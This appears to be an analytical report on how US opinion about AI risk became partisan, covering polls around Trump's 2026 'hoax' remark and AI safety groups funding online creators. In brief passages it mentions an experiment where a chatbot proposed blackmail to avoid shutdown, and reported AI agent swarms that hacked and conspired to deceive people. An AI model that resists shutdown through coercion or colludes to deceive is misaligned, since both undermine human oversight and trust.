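In the control group, 64% of voters already thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign a petition about it. Only 24% of the voters surveyed correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, when the other choices were a fixed set of rules and a replica of the human brain.

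The other participants read an invented political statement. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced version combined the two.

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention (points) | Change in share citing job losses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
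| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who were initially hopeful about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, while those who were worried responded more to the optimistic one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both polarization and political engagement, which would explain why politicians have been slow to take up the issue.

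That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would mistake them for a real leader's speech. Participants therefore had no party to follow or oppose, and the experiment shows only how people respond to a political argument about AI with no identified speaker. If an actual Democrat or Republican made the argument, the effect could be much closer to that of Trump's vaccine endorsement.

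Participants' survey answers were also a poor guide to whether they would sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

### What turns a new issue partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American state legislatures handled AI between 2019 and 2022, when they often passed laws with support from both parties. The researchers surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They describe four things that can trigger a party split:

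- **How people define the problem.** Presenting AI as something new may avoid old arguments. Presenting it as a cause of racial bias in policing brings in an argument the parties were already having.
- **Which policy they propose.** A task force to study AI offends few legislators. Broad regulation or a tax on robots raises familiar disputes about the size of government.
- **Who speaks for it.** Both parties may find academics credible, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one side on guard.
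- **Where the issue ends up.** Each established policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice, has its own officials, lobbyists and alliances. A bill on AI takes on the politics of the area it lands in.

AI affects many policy areas, so advocates could choose which one to work in. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, where a subsystem is a policy area together with the people who dominate it. Someone worried about biased algorithms might have more success with a bill on insurance pricing than with one on policing, even if the software has the same flaw in both. This strategy worked while AI did not clearly belong to any one subsystem, but it became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it.

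The survey had a response rate of about 2%. The case studies cover only laws that passed and leave out bills that failed because of partisan conflict, so the early period may look less partisan than it was. The account is still useful because it treats polarization as partly a result of advocates' choices. A sponsor of messages about AI risk chooses a problem, a policy and a messenger, and any of these choices could help turn the subject into one party's cause, even if the sponsor didn't intend it.

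Evidence on whether the parties had already split varies with who was asked and about what. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local policymakers supported regulation less than Democratic ones, but the gap showed signs of narrowing between 2022 and 2023, and by 2023 most of the Republicans supported it too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology made no clear difference. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found almost no party gap in concern among the American public, although The Washington Times (2026) reported a wide gap in views of AI companies a year later.

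Beliefs about who will gain or lose from AI could deepen a partisan split. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and her colleagues. People who expected AI to replace workers preferred policies that would slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred education and retraining. These views already correlated with party preferences, so a politician who wanted to make AI a party issue could build on existing differences. A single survey can't show whether people had adopted their party's view of AI or had applied the values that drew them to that party.

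### Warnings about China

One argument in the American debate is that strict rules would slow American companies and let China win the race to build advanced AI. This argument seems made to appeal to both parties, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how policymakers use it against regulation. In 2025, for example, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

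In September 2023, political scientists tested warnings about China, though not this argument, on 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. A control group read nothing. The others read a warning, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidizing its companies. Everyone then rated four policies: more military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with it, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries.

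Support for these policies rose in both parties, whoever gave the warning. The researchers estimated 24 effects, one for each combination of party, messenger and policy, and all were positive. The clearest hint of a widening gap was that Trump's warning raised support for military spending more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was only 0.2 points on a five-point scale and was not statistically significant. A similar experiment in 2019 had suggested that a warning from Trump would widen the gap between the parties. The researchers think the results differed because the parties had since come to agree that China was a threat. Hearing about that shared threat did not reduce the dislike between Democrats and Republicans.

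This suggests that the premise of the race argument can persuade people in both parties, even when it comes from the other side. The experiment did not test the argument's conclusion, that rules for American companies should be loosened. The closest policy it covered was financial support for strategic industries, and a person can want to subsidize AI companies and also want the government to test their models. Someone alarmed about Chinese theft of technology might even want stricter security rules for AI laboratories. If the parties come to disagree about regulating AI, they could still share a fear of China but draw opposite conclusions from it.

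### How long the effects last

Most survey experiments measure opinions within minutes of the message. Tappin and Hewitt (2023) noted in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of experiments had shown that party cues influence opinions, but that little was known about whether the influence lasts.

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, proposed that a message's effect should wear off quickly if it merely brings a consideration to mind, but last longer if it teaches people something new. The Mechanical Turk experiment fits this idea, since the comments about AI still affected workers' views several days later. If Coppock is right, a party's first clear statement on AI could have a fairly lasting effect because it would tell people something new, while repeating a position everyone already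 knows should have less effect.

The effects of partisan news can also outlast the survey. In November 2017, researchers assigned some Americans to read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana, an MSNBC article for it, or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion about 0.13 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which narrowly missed statistical significance. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the Fox article has about a 54% chance of holding a more conservative view than a random reader of the grocery article. The estimated effect was about the same a week later. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at either point.

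The same researchers ran two further experiments in July 2021, using articles and video clips about breaking up large technology companies. Some effects again lasted more than a week, although only 38% of participants returned for the second survey in one experiment and 54% in the other. Other research has found that effects fade faster, particularly for campaign advertising and for subjects on which people soon hear conflicting information, as they increasingly do about AI.

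It is even harder to measure whether effects build up when people hear similar messages repeatedly. The researchers had hoped to do this in the marijuana experiment but concluded that they would need an unrealistically large sample. A single article has a small effect, a second probably adds even less, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Regular followers of a news channel or creator may hear much the same view every week for years, and experiments with one or two articles can't show how much that changes their beliefs.

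## Trump's "hoax" remark and the polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Polls over the following weeks found Democrats considerably more worried about AI than Republicans. The evidence that his remark caused this split is weak, mainly because much of the gap had opened before he spoke.

### What Trump called a hoax

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him that weekend, and Elon Musk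 also called for more government oversight.

In Ireland on Sunday, September 13, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday, he published several posts on Truth Social, his social network. In one, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

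Journalists summarized these posts differently. The Altoona Mirror ran the same Associated Press story as ABC News, but under a headline about data centers, *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, took "hoax" to mean the company leaders' warnings. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quoted another post that used the word more narrowly, for the claim that AI would take over the world. The accounts are compatible because, on September 14, Trump used "hoax" for predictions of catastrophe, plus the vague "all other things bad", and "conspiracy" for opposition to AI and data centers.

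Five days later, on September 19, Trump widened the charge. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that he listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among hoaxes he blamed on Democrats, and wrote that this one had begun with an attack on data centers. This was a much clearer party cue than his first posts, which had mostly concerned the heads of AI companies, although he compared their warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. A Republican who saw only those first posts could have come to distrust Amodei without thinking of worry about AI as a Democratic cause.

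Republicans also heard from other figures on their own side. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with the president that people were too alarmed. But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data center companies had dug their own grave. Musk, who had called for more oversight, was popular with Republicans. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who viewed him favorably was 31 points larger than the share who viewed him unfavorably.

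Trump's tone later softened. On October 4 he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, however, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

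### How wide the party gap was

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, as reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Side by side, these results make it look as if the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from one point to 24 points in 15 months.

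The Pew and YouGov polls measure different things. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone can be more concerned than excited without thinking the risks are very serious. Pew also counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it. YouGov reported independents separately, which leaves more committed partisans in the two party groups and probably makes the gap between the parties look wider.

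The choice of cutoff can matter even more. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Suppose that exactly 85% of each party thought the risks were at least somewhat serious, and that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought they were very serious. The same answers would then give a party gap of zero if the pollster reported "at least somewhat serious" and 24 points if it reported "very serious".

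Other polls asked about speed or extinction. YouGov asked in spring 2026 whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and in late July whether AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults much the same question as the July poll from September 24 to 28, and Labow (2026) reported the answers in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

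| Date | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Spring 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| July 25–27, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
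| September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Both September gaps are wider than any earlier one, which is some reason to think the parties moved apart. But two July polls differ by 11 points, so much of the variation in this table comes from the questions.

### Whether the gap opened after the remark

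Asking the same question at different times gives a better test. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about this in 2023 and September 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

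Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were 17 points more worried. YouGov had this comparison online by September 15, the day after Trump's first "hoax" posts, so the people it surveyed had little or no time to react to them. That makes the comparison the strongest evidence against the claim that the remark created the split. Liberals and conservatives are not quite the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, but they overlap heavily.

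The partisan divide over data centers also predates Trump's posts. Stan reports that 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers to power AI in a *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters. The poll was published on September 15, so nearly all the interviews must have taken place before the posts. Smaller partisan differences over AI appeared earlier. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported that in 2025 Democrats were six to nine points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do more harm than good to the economy, the environment and themselves. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust AI.

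The remark could still have widened an existing gap between the parties. The two questions about speed come closest to a before-and-after comparison by party. Between late July and late September, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by eight points among Democrats and fell by two among Republicans, so the gap grew from 12 points to 22.

That change is only about as large as the margin of error. It depends on four figures, one for each party in each poll. If each has a margin of error of five points, which is typical for one party's respondents in a national poll, the change in the gap has a margin of about ten. The polls also came from different organizations, which recruit participants in different ways and worded their questions slightly differently.

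The timing fits the remark better in polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. Among Republicans, AI's net favorability (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in a survey from October 1 to 5. One plausible explanation is that the summer's alarming news put Republicans off AI and the president then reassured them.

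But the whole sample also became ten points more favorable between September and October. If Republicans made up two-fifths of it, everyone else must have become about six points more favorable, and Trump's reassurance is unlikely to have swayed most of them. Something else was probably improving AI's image at the same time. People can also like AI without thinking it is safe, since they may enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do.

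Trump may have affected Republicans' worry about AI even though it hardly changed. Suppose the company leaders' warnings alone would have raised the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast by eight points, and Trump's remarks lowered it by ten. A pollster would find the same two-point drop. The rise among Democrats is just as hard to interpret. They may have believed the warnings, or they may have reacted against Trump, as Democrats did when he endorsed the COVID-19 vaccine.

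### What else could have moved opinion

The company leaders' call for regulation came two days before the remark and was also an elite cue. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, unless the largest companies stood to benefit from the rules, as critics of earlier warnings suspected.

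Most people could not judge this for themselves, and few were inclined to trust these speakers. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Navigator, 83% did not know who Amodei was and 65% did not know who Altman was. The call may have mattered mainly because it brought AI risk into the news, where other people explained it.

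Worry was also rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared after the same week of warnings. Trump leads no British party, so his remark can't have worked there as an ordinary party cue. This suggests that the warnings, or the events behind them, could raise worry without American party politics.

Those events are another possible cause. The attack on Hugging Face was one of a series of hacks that showed AI agents could conspire to deceive people. But such news should have alarmed people in both parties, so it explains a general rise in worry better than a widening gap between them, unless Democrats were more likely to hear or believe it.

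Disputes over data centers could have widened the gap because they concern electricity bills, jobs and the environment, on which the parties already differ. Some people who call AI's risks "very serious" may be thinking of these local harms rather than extinction. Many Republicans also opposed having data centers nearby, contrary to Trump's claim that Democrats had invented the opposition. Zapler cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11% of Americans wanted a data center in their own community and Republicans rejected the idea by three to one.

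The midterm elections on November 3 made the debate over AI more partisan. Candidates were talking about AI and data centers while pollsters conducted their surveys, so voters heard cues from many politicians besides Trump.

Who holds the presidency probably also affects concern about AI, as it did worry about the budget deficit. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats between 2023, under Joe Biden, and June 2025, under Trump. But Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was in office, so distrust of Trump can't be the whole explanation.

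### Worry, rules and the people who would make them

The parties were closer on whether AI needs rules than on how much to worry about it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

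In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Assuming Republicans made up 27% of the adults polled, at least two-thirds of them did not oppose the standards, even if every opponent was a Republican. About two weeks after the president said that the only guardrail AI needed was himself, most of his party had not adopted that view.

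*Trump and AI* (2026) seems to confirm this for the days immediately after the remark. In its survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation as their priority for AI. But the published results name neither the pollster nor the sponsor. Their layout and description of the sample closely match those of a June poll from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026), which advocates government action on AI risks. This suggests, but does not prove, that AIPI was responsible. An anonymous poll deserves little weight on a subject where advocacy groups sponsor polls, and respondents choosing between "safety" and "innovation" weren't told what they would give up by choosing either.

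Party differences returned when a question mentioned such drawbacks, particularly falling behind China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that 63% of Americans in the Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Americans were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. Politico published the poll on September 16, so many of the interviews probably took place before Trump's remark. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. Republicans who wanted to win the race could therefore still share Democrats' concern about losing control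 of AI.

Trust in AI regulators was partisan long before the remark. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats who distrust an American regulator under Trump may want more rules but doubt that it would be strict enough.

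Neither party had won most voters' trust on AI. In an NBC News poll from around the start of March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of registered voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy, and another 24% saw little difference between them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats led by nine points in Navigator's poll, but 44% of respondents trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

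Approval of Trump's own handling of AI was also steady, at 30% in a July poll by Puck (2026), 31% in the AP-NORC poll and 33% in Navigator's October survey. Disapproval seems to jump from 47% in July to 67% in late September, then drop to 52%. Much of this swing is probably due to how easily people could avoid the question, since 22% told Puck's pollster they were unsure and almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll gave no opinion. The University of Massachusetts poll found that the share giving Trump poor marks on AI had risen seven points since its own March poll, to 57%. That is better evidence that his ratings fell, but the change took place over six months, so it can't be attributed to one week in September.

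### How to measure the effect of a remark

A panel, in which a pollster interviews the same people repeatedly, would give a much better answer. Ideally, the pollster would have asked them about AI before September 12 and then reinterviewed a random part of the panel each day. People reached on Sunday, September 13, could have heard Amodei's warning but not the "hoax" posts, while people reached on September 15 could have heard both. If Republicans were less worried in the second group while Democrats were equally or more worried, the summer's hacks or a dispute over data centers could not easily explain the difference.

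Following the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the remark widened the party gap by five points. A pollster who drew fresh samples before and after the remark would need about 3,100 people from each party each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A panel would need only about 940 from each party for the same chance, if people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7. The AP-NORC poll had 2,140 adults in total, so two polls of that size could easily miss a politically important effect.

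The pollster should also ask which statements people have heard, since a remark can't directly change the mind of someone who never heard of it. Around the beginning of October, 59% of Navigator's respondents had heard little or nothing about Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". If Zaller's model is right, the parties should have moved furthest apart among the people who follow politics most closely.

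Researchers could add a randomized experiment in which participants read Amodei's warning, Trump's post, both or neither. This would show whether Trump's words cancel the warning for Republicans or strengthen it for Democrats. The experiment would probably understate the original effect, because many participants would already have heard both messages.

Interviewing the panel again in late November would be another test. Trump was more open to guardrails by then, so Republicans who take their cue from him should have become more open too.

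## AI safety groups that pay online creators

AI safety groups don't have large audiences of their own, so some of them pay online creators who do. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, drew a total of just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026. One episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

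Paying online creators was a change of strategy. For a decade, rich donors from the technology industry had given hundreds of millions of dollars to groups that tried to convince elite institutions that AI could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, now sees a "massive awareness gap with the public" and thinks creators can close it.

Most Americans agreed with the 2023 statement in polls, but few voters rank AI as a top issue, which suggests that the gap is mostly in how much priority people give it. Creators might also help raise that priority, because their subscribers hear from them every week.

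### What the money pays for

ControlAI sponsors individual videos. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, also supports creators over longer periods. It launched a digital media accelerator in 2025, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month according to the application form, and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute asks for creators who already have a following, especially those who would cover AI safety regularly. The page's examples include a TikTok account for daily AI news and a short series about jobs on an existing education channel.

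Mox, one of the organizations behind a fellowship for creators, called this kind of funding "attention arbitrage". It estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, $100,000 a month would buy 200,000 hours of viewing a month. But the estimate comes from a pitch for a new program, and it measures viewing time, which may have little to do with what viewers believed afterwards.

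The Frame Fellowship supports creators themselves. Its first round ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026 and took 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. A listing for *The Frame Fellowship* offered flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. In return, fellows had to devote 60% of what they published during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or the risk of catastrophe.

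*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of the founders, reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which received an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. The total was only about four times the views of the SciShow episode. Cheap videos by lesser-known creators are a slow way to reach people, unless some of those creators later become famous.

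About 60% of the fellows, or six or seven people, later received funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. The fellowship therefore also works as a recruitment channel. A fellow who hopes for a contract has a reason to make videos these groups will like, even if nobody asks for such videos.

The second round, from September 7 to November 15, 2026, tied some fellows more closely to particular groups. *Meet the fellows* lists 14 people. One was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into content for a general audience. Another, an investigative journalist, was to make videos with The Midas Project about holding AI companies accountable. The founder had advertised this "Amplifier" track to AI safety organizations as a way to spread their messages.

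### Who chooses the message

ControlAI helped write at least one of the videos it was involved in, a collaboration with the YouTube channel Rational Animations arguing that AI vastly smarter than humanity would pose a significant risk of extinction. According to the announcement, *RA x ControlAI video*, Miotti wrote the script with Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online text about that risk, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback.

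The video ended by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI, which bothered some sympathetic viewers. In the comments on *RA x ControlAI video* at LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, one person called the video great but wished it had given a general overview of what people can do. The commenter thought that tying the video to one organization made it more likely to end up betraying people's trust. Another user conceded that a general ending would have aged better, but asked whether the commenter objected to ControlAI in particular.

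The Future of Life Institute and Frame have more influence over topics than over scripts. In September 2026, the institute prioritized three topics: the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and the alternatives to it, harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. Creators propose their own ideas, but the institute wants applicants who are interested in raising awareness of AI risk, so a creator who thinks the risk is exaggerated would be a poor fit. Frame's 60% rule doesn't restrict fellows' opinions, so skeptical videos could in principle count toward the quota. But Frame looked for people who had already engaged with AI safety when it chose its second group of fellows.

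Some creators need no direction from donors, because they already hold the views that the money would help them spread. One applicant on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, had been communications director of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. He asked for a year's salary to make videos and promised to state "consistently and firmly" that AI threatens human extinction. He had already been making such videos for about three months while living off his savings, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

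He also acknowledged that viral clips that mention no solution might make people feel defeated, and that using the language of one political faction might drive others away.

### What viewers can find out about the money

The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which leaves the wording and placement to them. For example, SciShow opened the description of its episode *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* by saying that it "was produced in partnership with the Future of Life Institute", and directed viewers to an article on the institute's website. This tells readers that the institute was involved, but "partnership" could mean that it paid SciShow, helped with the facts, or helped write the script.

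ControlAI's sponsorship of a SciShow episode was also public. The video's description included an invitation to use the group's campaign tools, and critics attacked the group by name as the sponsor.

Frame's support is harder to label because it isn't tied to a single video. Frame provides a stipend and free housing for two months, during which a creator may post dozens of videos, some of them about other subjects. Someone who comes across one of these videos a year later has no obvious reason to ask how its creator was funded.

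Full disclosure would also include who funds the group paying the creator. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that generally lets a nonprofit keep its donors' names private. The page names no donors. ControlAI's entry in the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), lists between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025, practically all of it from Secure Future Research, for general purposes. The entry gives a Washington address, so it probably leaves out the British company's income. A viewer would still need to find out who funds Secure Future Research.

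The accelerator's page does not list the Future of Life Institute's donors. Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable present the Frame fellowship in partnership with ControlAI and two other organizations, according to another applicant's page on Manifund. ControlAI is therefore involved in both training and hiring creators.

### A sponsored episode and a presenter with doubts

ControlAI paid for *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode of SciShow, which has almost 8.5 million subscribers, according to UTS (2026). Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science communicators, presented the episode but does not fully share the sponsor's view. "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, adding that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is "very weird".

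Green said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critical essay at fromjason.xyz places the Soares interview before the sponsored episode, so it seems unlikely that ControlAI's money created Green's interest in the subject.

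The money probably affected which of Green's views reached the larger audience. His personal channel has more than 3 million subscribers, well under half as many as SciShow. People who followed both channels could hear Soares, the skeptics, and Green's own uncertainty, while those who watched only SciShow got the episode that a campaign group had paid for. When a creator takes several views seriously, as Green does, a sponsor can choose which one to promote.

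The essay's most specific complaint is about the word "extinction", which Green left out when he read the 2023 statement almost verbatim. The omission made the signatories seem to be calling for action on "the risk from AI" in general. The video's description also left the word out, although it sent viewers to ControlAI's website, which used it in its first sentence. The essay suggests that Green may have wanted to worry viewers just enough to make them click.

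Another explanation is that Green doubts that AI will cause extinction and did not want to say that it might. In either case, the change misrepresents what the experts signed. It also makes their claim milder, which is inconsistent with the complaint that sponsored videos exaggerate. Without "extinction", far more people could accept the sentence, including those who worry only about fraud or unemployment, and they might then attribute to the famous signatories a view that the signatories never expressed.

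The essay makes a serious mistake in claiming that Green confused the statement with a different document when he said that Nobel Prize winners had signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the statement and won Nobel Prizes in 2024.

This was an unusual kind of sponsorship. When a technology reviewer pauses a tablet review to advertise a screen protector, viewers can tell where the review stops. Here, the essay argues, "The video itself is the advertisement." Viewers who know how to discount a sales pitch had no pause to alert them, so they would have had to be suspicious of the whole episode or none of it.

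ControlAI was paying largely for Green's credibility, which turned out to be fragile. In the summer of 2026, he accidentally read out AI-written phrasing he had left in a script. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that Green had apologized to his fans for using AI in his videos and would make fewer videos. His viewers seem to have minded a few borrowed words a great deal because they had believed the words were his. Creators therefore also have a reason to be careful about how much of a script a sponsor writes.

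### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At the event that closed Frame's first round, he told the fellows about a video he had made on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video later reached 10 million views.

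Spartz could point to something in the paper to support the new title, but the title presented a detail as the main finding. The experiment tested what a chatbot would do when it faced being shut down, and it became known for the chatbot's use of blackmail. No real person was blackmailed or killed. "Murder" in a headline normally means that somebody has died, and people who scroll past a video see its title without hearing the qualifications.

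Blackmail by a chatbot is already a striking result, and it could reasonably make someone worry about AI. Calling it something stronger overstates the evidence. A viewer who later learns what the experiment involved may then dismiss the whole subject as hype, including the part that was true.

Spartz reported no change to the video except its title. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because YouTube may have begun recommending the video for other reasons. Still, creators who hear the story will conclude that a new title can bring more views, and this audience was new creators learning how to cover AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not describe the video as sponsored. YouTube pays creators according to their audience whether or not an AI safety group also pays them, so they are tempted to choose titles for views either way, and a sponsor that judges them by views adds to that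 temptation.

Spartz has since moved toward fictional stories, including some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. He said stories about disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion." Viewers at least have a better chance of recognizing that these stories are fiction.

### Whether creators change minds

View counts show only that people clicked. The best evidence that creators can also change political opinions comes from a field experiment during the 2024 US election campaign. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged most participants to follow five new creators each, whom an algorithm matched to their tastes.

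The researchers assigned some participants creators who mainly made progressive political videos. Others were assigned creators known for subjects such as food, fashion or history, who occasionally made a progressive video about policy. A third group was assigned creators who avoided politics. For comparison, the researchers sent some people nothing and sent others short texts and emails on the same policy issues.

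A recommendation alone had only a modest effect on what people watched, so the researchers also offered some participants $20 every two weeks for answering questions about non-political details in the videos. The main results are for this group, which had roughly 360 people for each type of creator. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator over the four and a half months.

| Creators followed | Videos made per creator | Share that were political | Political videos per creator | Direction in which policy views moved |
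|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly political, progressive | 192 | 77% | about 148 | Left |
| Mainly apolitical, progressive | 118 | 20% | about 23 | Left |
| Non-political | 120 | 10% | about 12 | Right |

Around the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who followed non-political creators, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This means a random person following progressive creators would be more liberal than a random person following non-political ones about 53% of the time. Part of the gap arose because people following non-political creators moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes caused this shift by leading people to spend more time on social media when conservative content was doing well there.

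The results on donations are more convincing because they held in comparisons with both people who followed non-political creators and people who received no intervention. In January 2025, following progressive creators of either kind shifted donations toward liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points. People who followed the mainly political creators were also several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. But the creators had no detectable effect on turnout, protest or other political activity, which is discouraging for a group like ControlAI that wants viewers to contact their representatives.

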